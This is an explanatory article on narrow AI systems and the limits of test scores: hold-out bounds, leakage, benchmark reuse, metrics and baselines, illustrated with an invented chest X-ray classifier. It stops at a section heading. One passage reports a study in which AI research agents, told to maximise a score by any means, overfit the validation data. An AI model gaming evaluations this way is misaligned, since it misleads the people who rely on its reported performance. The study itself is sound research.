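# Narrow AI systems and what their test scores do not guarantee

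## What makes an AI system narrow?

A narrow AI system is one that its makers specify by one task, one metric and one operating context. The task is the mapping the system has to perform, such as from a misspelled sentence to a correct one. The metric is the rule that turns the system's outputs on a set of cases into a number. The operating context is the place, period, equipment, population and users for which the makers intend the system. Examples include spelling checkers, chess engines, filters for abusive comments, programs that read medical scans, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

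Narrow systems are usually contrasted with general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more general still. The term is contested, but it mostly refers to a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers disagree about where narrow ends and general begins, and some doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. European Union law applies its own test.

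Many texts use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase with a different meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he called "weak AI" the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. He called "strong AI" the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind. Searle's dispute is about minds, and the number of tasks a machine can perform does not settle it. Someone could consistently hold that a chess program has a rudimentary mind, or that a machine able to do every office job has none. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "Levels of AGI", leaves strong AI aside because scientists can measure what a machine does but have no agreed method for finding out whether it is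 conscious.

### An invented X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital has a program for reading chest X-rays. The program and the figures below are invented. Its task is to label each X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its metric is accuracy, the share of X-rays it labels correctly. Its operating context is this one hospital, with its current machines, patients and radiologists.

The developers begin with a collection of the hospital's past X-rays, each labelled with the correct answer as doctors established it. They split the collection in two. A learning algorithm uses the larger part, the training set, to adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The developers keep the other part, the test set, out of training. A program could score 100% on the training images simply by memorising them, which would not help it classify the next patient's X-ray.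 Only images it was not trained on give an idea of how well it does on new ones.

The test set holds 2,000 images, and in 400 of them the patient has pneumonia. The classifier produces these results:

| | Output "pneumonia" | Output "no pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ill | 376 | 24 | 400 |
| Patient not ill | 96 | 1,504 | 1,600 |
| Total | 472 | 1,528 | 2,000 |

The table shows 24 missed cases and 96 false alarms. Accuracy is (376 + 1,504) / 2,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia that the classifier flags, which is 376 / 400, or 94%. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia that it clears, which is 1,504 / 1,600, or 94%. In real systems, these three figures are rarely equal.

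A score is the value of the metric on a test set, so this classifier's score is 94%. The hospital wants to know how often the classifier will be right about future patients. To estimate that from the score, it needs an assumption about where the images come from. The input distribution of a setting is how often each kind of case, with its correct answer, occurs there. For the hospital, this includes the share of patients who have pneumonia, the share who are elderly, the share of films taken at the bedside with a portable machine, and how often the disease shows only as a faint shadow.

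Statisticians call cases independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Ten films of one patient are not independent, since whatever misleads the classifier on one will probably mislead it on the rest. Films from before and after a change of X-ray machine may not be identically distributed. If the test images and the future patients are all i.i.d. draws from one distribution, then 94% is a fair estimate of average performance on those patients, within the sampling error for 2,000 cases. Without that assumption, 94% describes performance only on the 2,000 test images, and any wider claim needs further argument.

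### Why the context is part of the definition

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues that success at a task belongs to an agent together with its context, because the agent's performance will generally not survive if the context is free to vary. The paper defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and illustrates dispositions with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb that someone screws in. No one or two of these parts will light the bulb without the rest, so the disposition belongs to the whole assembly. On this view, the classifier's skill belongs to the classifier and its hospital setting together, so the operating context should be part of the definition.

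Their full thesis is broader than a definition of narrow systems requires. They apply it to people and animals too, and conclude that intelligences are incommensurable, so no single scale can rank them. Researchers who rank machines against people on common tests are unlikely to accept that. But the more modest premise, that performance depends on the surroundings as well as the program, is enough to justify including the surroundings in the specification. This conceptual argument does not show how much performance will change when the surroundings do. The X-ray classifier might do just as well at the next hospital, but its score at the first one does not establish that.

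### Accounts of narrowness

The three-part definition of narrowness is based on what the system's makers specified. Other accounts are based on what the system can do when something changes, or on how many things it can do.

Goertzel, whose earlier edited book helped to popularise the term AGI, offers something close to a practical test in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). If the context or the task changes a little, people will typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it performs as well as it did. The X-ray classifier is narrow by this test because if the hospital also wants it to find rib fractures, engineers must gather new labels and train it again. By contrast, a radiologist who moves to a hospital with unfamiliar machines mostly adjusts without anyone's help.

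Goertzel does not say how large a change counts as "a little", although whether a system can cope with a change depends on its size and no system can cope with every change. He accepts that this is true of people too, since no real system with limited time and resources is completely general. He judged the language models of mid-2023 to be narrow, but conceded that they do not look it, because their range is wider than any individual person's. He therefore suggested "closed-scope" as a better word. A closed-scope system may cover an enormous number of tasks (here, a subset of those with examples on the Internet) and still be unable to apply what it has learned to anything very different. His verdict on the models of 2023 is little evidence about later ones, but his term is useful because it separates the size of a system's range from its inability to go beyond that range, two properties that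 the word "narrow" combines.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) is mainly concerned with how systems handle tasks outside the range they were prepared for. It separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and traces the distinction to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky saw AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, saw it as making machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A test set of X-rays measures success only in Minsky's sense.

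Chollet then grades systems by generalization, which he describes informally as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones.

| Degree of generalization | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Cases that leave no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-scoped set of tasks, after dense sampling | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
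| Broad, or "flexibility" | A broad category of related tasks and environments, including situations that the makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

The X-ray classifier is an example of local generalization. "New cases from a known distribution" is nearly the i.i.d. assumption, so a test-set score is a natural measure of local generalization. It is a much worse measure of broad generalization, because the makers would have to sample situations they could not foresee.

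Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalization by who must not have seen a case before. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle cases that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they also be new to its developers. Suppose that the engineers look through the 2,000 test images, notice that the classifier overlooks faint shadows near the diaphragm, and write a rule to catch them. The test cases are still new by the system-centric standard, because the learning algorithm has never processed them, but they are no longer new by the developer-aware standard, and a higher score would partly reflect what the engineers saw. Developers should therefore keep the test set hidden from themselves as well as from the algorithm.

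Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold of performance. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

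"Levels of AGI" rates systems separately on performance and generality, so a system can be both narrow and superhuman. AlphaFold is one example, because it performs a single task above the level of the world's top scientists. The chess computer Deep Blue is one level lower, as Exceptional Narrow AI. The paper rates ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging as a general system, because a general rating depends on the minimum performance over most tasks.

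The invented classifier's score of 94% does not place it at any level of the scheme, because the levels depend on how a system ranks against people. Nobody has tested radiologists on the same 2,000 images, and they might score 90% or 98%, so the hospital doesn't know how the classifier compares with them.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count towards generality and what proportion of them a system must master. A later appraisal, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits them with making generality an explicit axis but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. Morris and colleagues estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 is an Expert narrow system, since it draws better than most people. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best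 work. The level of a narrow system can therefore depend on who uses it, which is another reason to count users as part of the operating context.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the division between narrow and general systems but find it too coarse. They argue that people need to know how narrow or general a system is to forecast its effects on the world. Their scale has six levels. G.0 is no ability. An agent at G.1 masters one specific task but cannot transfer that ability even to closely related tasks, as with the Go program AlphaGo. An agent at G.2 masters a family of related tasks, as with Waymo's driverless cars. G.3 covers several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities, as ChatGPT-3.5 did. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They assign levels by describing each system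 rather than testing it, so the scale is better for sorting systems than for measuring them.

These accounts disagree about driving. Morris and colleagues expect that even a car able to drive itself everywhere would count as narrow, at one of the two highest levels of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put today's driverless cars one step above the bottom of their working range. Chollet classes a car that drives itself everywhere as broad generalization, a degree that he thought arguably no AI system had reached by 2019. They disagree because they count different things. Driving is narrow if you count tasks, since it is one activity or one bundle of tasks, but broad if you count the unforeseen situations that can arise on a road, which are open-ended. The range of situations matters more for anyone reading a test score, because a test set can only sample situations that somebody thought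 to collect.

The newest of these schemes has no overall level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose profiling a system on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of a sample of adults whom the system outperforms. They say explicitly that such tests do not replace trials on the important workflows where the system will be deployed. A system with an excellent profile would still need to be tested in a hospital before anyone relied on it to read that hospital's X-rays.

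### Chess in a person and in a program

All of these accounts distinguish skill at one task from general ability. In everyday experience, though, a person who is outstanding at something difficult is usually capable of much else. Chollet uses chess to explain why skill at one task is evidence of general ability in people but not in programs.

Nobody is born knowing chess or predisposed to it in particular, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would have served for many other things. In a person, then, skill at chess is good evidence of that ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using minimax and tree search. In outline, such a program works through possible moves and the replies to them, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest answers. Deep Blue did not need all the abilities that chess had seemed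 to require when the psychologist Allen Newell listed them in 1973, which included planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither that knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games.

A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. Strong chess is therefore good evidence that a person has a general capacity to learn, because it would be astonishing if someone without that capacity played well. It is much weaker evidence that a program has this capacity, because designers can build a program specifically for chess and use any shortcut that works, so we should expect strong play even without a general capacity to learn.

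Chollet argues that developers can produce skill with data just as they can with hand-written rules, so a system that learns from data can still be narrow. He imagines a program that stores past situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. This program does learn in a limited sense, and given unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

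Chollet's broader judgement that deep learning systems generalize only locally was about the systems of 2019 and may not hold for later ones. Either way, before concluding from a program's skill at one task that it has other abilities, an observer has to know how the program acquired that skill or test it on other tasks.

According to Chollet, performance on a task is an adequate measure of success if and only if the whole aim is to handle the task as initially specified, so that the metric captures everything people expect of the system. If the hospital wants only correct pneumonia labels on its own X-rays, the classifier's inability to read a knee X-ray or explain what a lung does is not a defect. The score is no longer adequate once the hospital expects the classifier to handle situations its developers did not plan for, adapt when the task or the surroundings change, or take on another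 job. For example, a radiologist looking for pneumonia may also notice a tumour, but the classifier has no output for tumours, and missing one would not lower its 94% score.

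## What does a test score prove?

The X-ray classifier scored 94%, which means it got 120 of its 2,000 test images wrong, a test error of 6%. Its true error is the share of images it would get wrong over an unlimited supply from the same input distribution. Nobody can observe the true error directly, but a short statistical calculation limits how far it is likely to be from 6%.

### The hold-out bound

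Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, sets out the result, known as the hold-out bound because it relies on cases that the developers held out of training. It needs m test cases that are i.i.d. and independent of the training data. It also needs a small number δ (delta), which is the accepted risk of an unlucky test set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

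where ln is the natural logarithm. For the X-ray classifier, m is 2,000, and a 5% risk makes δ equal to 0.05. Since ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, the margin is the square root of 3.69/4,000, or about 3 percentage points. A test error of 6% therefore supports the claim that the classifier is wrong on at most about 9% of images from this distribution.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. Each test image scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected value of each score is the true error, and the average of the scores is the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). The same bound holds for exceeding the expected value by ε or more, so the probability of a gap of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this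 bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin in the formula.

The 95% is a property of the method. If many hospitals each drew a fresh test set and calculated a limit this way, the true error would lie below the limit for at least 95% of them. No single hospital can tell from its score whether its own true error is below its limit.

The bound has a wide margin because it holds for any classifier and any distribution of images. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each number lies between 0 and 1. A calculation specific to right-or-wrong answers, based on the binomial distribution, puts the true error between about 5% and 7%, while the hold-out bound gives 3% to 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases, and a margin of one point would take more than 18,000 images. Nagarajan also points out that the bound doesn't explain why a classifier that learned from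 one set of images should do well on another.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases. Suppose the 2,000 test images are ten films from each of 200 patients. In the worst case the classifier gets all ten films of a patient right or all ten wrong, so the test set contains only 200 independent results. Putting m = 200 into the formula gives a margin of 9.6 points instead of 3.

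The inequality also covers independent cases whose expected values differ, so the test error would still be close to the average error on the kinds of image in the test set. The requirement that cases be identically distributed is needed to apply that error rate to future patients. If half the test images came from a machine that the hospital has since scrapped, the 6% partly measures performance on that machine.

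Finally, the proof assumes that the classifier is fixed before the test set is drawn. Suppose developers instead see the test set first and write a program that memorises the 2,000 test images with their labels and answers "no pneumonia" to every other image. Its test error is 0%, but its true error is about 20% if a fifth of the hospital's patients are ill. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. As Nagarajan explains, only a small fraction of possible test sets are misleading for each classifier, but the inequality does not identify them. Developers who work from the test set can produce a classifier for which that test set is misleading.

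Choosing among several classifiers by their test scores is a milder violation, and it can sometimes be corrected exactly. If the developers wrote down all k candidates before looking at the test set, the chance that at least one of the k scores is misleading is at most k times the chance for one. This is called a union bound, and it lets the developers correct the margin by replacing δ with δ/k. For 100 candidates, the margin rises from 3 points to 4.6. This simple correction doesn't work if the developers design each new classifier after seeing how the last one scored, because the list of candidates was not fixed in advance.

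### Averages and groups

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average error across all patients. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 test images come from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds, and that the classifier gets 60 of these wrong. For these patients, it does worse than a coin toss. If it gets another 60 wrong among the remaining 1,900, an error of 3.2%, the total is still 120 out of 2,000, or 6%, and "at most about 9%" is still correct for the hospital's patients as a whole.

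A limit on the average error also limits the error in large groups. If the true average error is at most 9%, the error in a group that makes up half of all cases can be at most 18%, because a higher rate would by itself push the average above 9%. But if a group makes up less than 9% of cases, the classifier could be wrong about every one of them.

The remedy is to calculate the error separately for each group, but smaller groups have wider margins. With 100 portable films, the margin is about 14 points, so the true error on such films could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A sample that small can reveal a serious problem, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a group is safe. Sensitivity also has a wider margin, because the developers measured it on only the 400 patients with pneumonia. The margin is 6.8 points, so a measured sensitivity of 94% supports a claim of "at least about 87%".

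Checking more groups also makes it more likely that at least one result is misleading by chance. If the hospital examines 20 groups of 100 images and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% probability, the union bound widens each margin from 14 to 18 percentage points. The hospital can also only check groups that somebody recorded. If the image files do not show which scanner took them, the hospital cannot separate the portable films' results from the average.

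### Failures that never occurred in the test

A simpler rule, called the rule of three, applies to rare failures. Suppose the hospital worries that the program will crash on some images, but the program did not crash on any of the 2,000 in the test set. If the true crash rate is p, the probability of no crashes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, which is about 3. So after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

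For n = 2,000 the limit is 0.15%. If the hospital takes 100,000 films a year, a test with no failures is compatible with up to 150 crashes a year. The hold-out bound gives a limit of about 3% for the same result, twenty times higher. To support a claim of less than one failure per million films, the hospital would need to test three million films without a failure.

The sample size that matters is the number of test cases in which the failure could have occurred. If the test set has 30 films of children and the classifier reads all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for children is about 10%, however large the rest of the test set is.

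### Using one test set many times

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Researchers rarely work like this. They use the same public benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed test set, for years, and they use earlier scores to develop new methods. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that even when the test cases are secret, each published score reveals some information about the test set, so models built in response to those scores are no longer independent of it. In theory, reliably evaluating a long series of such models can require much more data than evaluating models fixed beforehand.

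In practice the damage turned out to be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post datasets and contestants compete to build the best model. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but their private score only at the end. If contestants were adapting to the peculiarities of the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

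The public and private scores were close, even though the busiest competition had more than 35,000 submissions. In competitions scored by accuracy, the leading entries sometimes had higher public scores than private ones, typically by less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps than chance would produce when they used a stricter statistical test, so they do not claim that there was no overfitting. Most of the competitions with large gaps had another defect. One had a public test set of 90 cases. In another, about 4,000 test cases came from only seven people, an extreme version of the repeated films above. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against this kind of overfitting.

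Many researchers had expected worse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by such findings.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately used the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, such as how fast the system learns. Normally, developers compare settings on a validation set, a separate portion of the data, and use the test set only for the final score. The experiment covered five datasets of images, signals and text, with eight network designs for each, and 36,000 trained models in all. In every run, the researchers trained 30 models with different settings, then compared the model that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on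 the test set.

Choosing settings on the test set inflated the score, and the effect was statistically significant on all five datasets. But in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it did not raise the score at all, nearly always because choosing on the validation set had led to the same settings. On a dataset of sentence pairs, this happened in only 13% of runs. For 20 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset in the main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for excessive adaptation of settings to validation data and found none in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

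Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on the test set as long as they report it. This is reasonable for a ranking in which every competitor does the same, but less reassuring for a hospital, which needs to know how large a system's error actually is. Tuning on the test set can only raise a score, unlike variation between runs, which can also lower it. Their main experiment also allowed only 30 tries per run, and a development team may make many more.

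One explanation for why reuse does so little harm is that successful methods have short descriptions, which leave little room for the peculiarities of a test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests this explanation. The mathematics extends the union bound from a list of classifiers to a list of possible histories. Suppose that developers submit up to 50 models in turn and learn only whether each one beats the best so far. Everything they know about the evaluation data is then a string of yes-or-no answers. If there are seven improvements in total, about 14 million strings could have led to the last one. The margin depends on the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 evaluation cases it grows only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

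In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues used AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, searched for a good model and received validation scores as it worked. Another summarised the resulting method in a prompt of as few as 32 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from only that prompt and the training data. It largely succeeded across eight datasets, so the useful part of what the first agent had learned from its validation scores fit into a short prompt.

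Bertran and colleagues got a different result when they gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. The evidence that reusing test sets does little harm therefore comes from people and programs that saw only scores and mostly tried ordinary methods, and it does not establish that reuse is safe with an optimiser that can read the test cases.

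### Leakage

Information from the test set can reach the system through scores, when researchers reuse the test set, or through the data, which is called leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship usually inflates the score because it is absent from the distribution the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

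Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields in which other researchers had documented leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. Their running list, on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals do not show how common leakage is across science, because the list includes only fields in which someone looked for errors and found them. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a minimum, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

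Their classification has eight types. The examples here apply them to the invented hospital.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developers measure accuracy on the training images. |
| Preparing training and test data together | They make slightly altered copies of the pneumonia films, and only then split the collection. |
| Selecting inputs with the test data | They use all the films, including the test films, to find out which measurements predict pneumonia best. |
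| Duplicates | The same film is in both sets under two file names. |
| Illegitimate inputs | The program also receives the patient's prescriptions, which include antibiotics that a doctor ordered after diagnosing pneumonia. |
| Data from the future | A program that forecasts admissions trains on months later than those in its test set. |
| Dependent cases | A patient's Monday film is in the training set and the Wednesday film is in the test set. |
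| Biased sampling of the test set | The developers leave out films on which doctors disagreed. |

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these claims depended on leakage. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, some of the inputs were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

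In medical data, the same patient often appears in both the training set and the test set. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 brain images from 233 patients. They trained four networks twice, first keeping all of a patient's images in the same set and then dividing the images without regard to patients. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the three types of tumour, was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when they ignored patients. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%. They found no exact duplicates, so repeated images cannot explain the difference. But they do not attribute all of it to the networks recognising patients, because the two methods also produce different training and test sets. When they kept the test images the same and varied only whether the training set included other images of the same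 patients, just one of five statistical tests showed a clear effect.

The size of the inflation varies widely between datasets. In recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that splitting by recording instead of by person overstated the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20. The AUROC is the probability that a system ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a proper split, the AUROC was still about 0.69 to 0.78, so the voices do carry information about the disease. In a second Parkinson's dataset, the model tested with a proper split did no better on new patients than predicting the average. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work on microscope slides in which having small image tiles from the same patient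 in both the training and test sets inflated results by up to 41 points.

Removing suspect cases and checking whether the score drops can fail to detect leakage. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a widely used public collection of brain scans, 28.8% of the official test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. Removing all of them changed the balanced accuracy of nine types of network by less than one point on average.

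The test set could still be unsound, because removing duplicates leaves other kinds of leakage in place. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also had images in the training set. The collection also combined scans from several sources with different proportions of tumours. A program given only file properties, such as each image's size and dimensions, could tell tumour scans from healthy ones with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Developers therefore have to check images, patients and sources directly, since a stable score is no evidence that the data are clean.

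Such checks are difficult when the data are public. Language models learn from text from the web, which may include the questions in their tests. This problem is called contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found 13.8% of a sample of exam questions online with their answers, although this does not prove that any model trained on them. In biology, researchers often try to keep the test data independent of the training data by testing on an entire study left out of training. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, found near-identical samples in different public studies, some probably from the same patient, so even a test on a separate study can include patients from the training data.

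## What does the metric leave out?

A classifier can satisfy every assumption of the hold-out bound and still serve the hospital badly. The metric may ignore how much each kind of error matters, or the labels may record something different from what the hospital cares about. A better metric can fix the first problem, but no metric that only compares outputs with labels can reveal the second.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

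In the hospital's test of 2,000 images, the invented X-ray classifier, Classifier A, missed 24 cases and raised 96 false alarms. An invented rival, Classifier B, missed 104 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the same images. Each made 120 errors, so both have an accuracy of 94%. Their other measures differ, including precision, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
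|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, also called recall | 94% | 74% |
| Specificity | 94% | 99% |
| Precision | 80% | 95% |

Classifier B misses more than a quarter of the patients with pneumonia. Whether that makes it worse than Classifier A depends on how harmful each type of error is. A missed patient may go home without treatment, while a false alarm may take a radiologist a few minutes to check. If the hospital judges that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, Classifier A's errors are as bad as 24 × 20 + 96 = 576 false alarms, and Classifier B's are as bad as 104 × 20 + 16 = 2,096.

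More generally, if a miss is as bad as c false alarms, the two classifiers' total harms are 24c + 96 and 104c + 16, which are equal only when c is 1. Anyone who ranks the classifiers by accuracy therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The test data can't determine the right value of c, which depends on medicine and on how many alarms the staff can handle. Using a single value of c for every miss is also a simplification, because missing a severe pneumonia is worse than missing a mild one.

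The problem is worse for rare diseases. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that accuracy can hide a severe imbalance between ill and healthy patients, so precision and recall suit a rare-disease detector better. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Precision, however, changes with how common the disease is.

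### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Classifiers A and B might even be the same program with different thresholds. Many classifiers compute a number between 0 and 1 for each image, and the developers choose the threshold above which the output becomes "pneumonia". Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. Classifier A would be the point with 94% sensitivity and 6% false alarms, and Classifier B the point with 74% and 1%. The area under this curve (AUROC) measures how well the program ranks ill patients above healthy ones. Joining the two points to each other and to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96.

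The AUROC is useful for comparing programs before anyone has chosen a threshold. But if A and B were the same program run at two thresholds, they would have the same AUROC, even though the cost of their errors differs by a factor of more than three. The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use.

Choosing a threshold sensibly requires a calibrated classifier, which is one whose scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the patients it scores at 0.3 turn out to be ill. Suppose a patient's true probability of pneumonia is p, and a miss does 20 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. The expected harm is 20p if the patient is cleared and 1 − p if the patient is flagged. Flagging is therefore better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 4.8%.

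If the program outputs half the true probability for every patient, the ranking of patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC. But a patient whose true probability is 8% now gets 4% and falls below the threshold, which raises the expected loss from 0.92 units to 1.6. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a program that gave every patient 20% would be calibrated in this hospital, where a fifth of the test patients are ill, but could not distinguish them from the rest.

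### A score needs a baseline

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would achieve. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 80% accurate on the hospital's test set, 14 points below Classifier A. The best trivial method depends on the metric. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, clearing everybody is as bad as 8,000 false alarms, while flagging everybody produces only 1,600. Classifier B's errors are equivalent to 2,096, so the hospital would do better to have a radiologist check every film than to rely on Classifier B, even though it is 94% accurate.

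Researchers sometimes don't compare their model with a trivial method, or they choose one that is too easy to beat. Genetics provides a well-documented example. Biologists turn a gene's activity up or down, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of other genes responds. Testing every pair of genes in the laboratory would take an enormous number of experiments, so it would be valuable to predict the results with a program. Several research groups built deep learning models to do this, and first trained some of them on data from millions of cells.

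*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, Nature Methods, 2025) compared seven such models with deliberately crude methods. The main dataset covered 100 genes that biologists had activated one at a time and 124 pairs they had activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the data.

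The additive baseline predicts that the effects of two genes add up. On a logarithmic scale, if activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. It uses no data on pairs. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger prediction error than the baseline.

No model beat a simple baseline at predicting interactions, where two genes together do something that their separate effects would not suggest. If addition is a good guess for most pairs, these are the cases where the models could be most useful. The additive baseline cannot predict interactions by definition, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that always predicts no change. For single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, no model consistently did better than predicting the average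 response in that data.

The earlier papers reported success partly because they used easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it for single-gene perturbations with a no-change prediction, a method based on an inferred gene network, and a deep learning model called CPA. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, CPA was not designed to predict the effects of unseen perturbations. They also found that the linear model in another paper's comparison appeared to predict no change for any unseen gene.

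The researchers might have run other people's models badly, so they asked the models' developers to review their code. Their results cover only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar result at the drug company Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. Simple averages also performed about as well as three established models on *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets.

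*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, notes that foundation models, which are first trained on large general collections of cells, do better on some newer metrics, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It adds that researchers should choose metrics for the intended application. Baselines alone cannot settle which method is better, because the result depends partly on what researchers count as a good prediction.

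### When the label is not the goal

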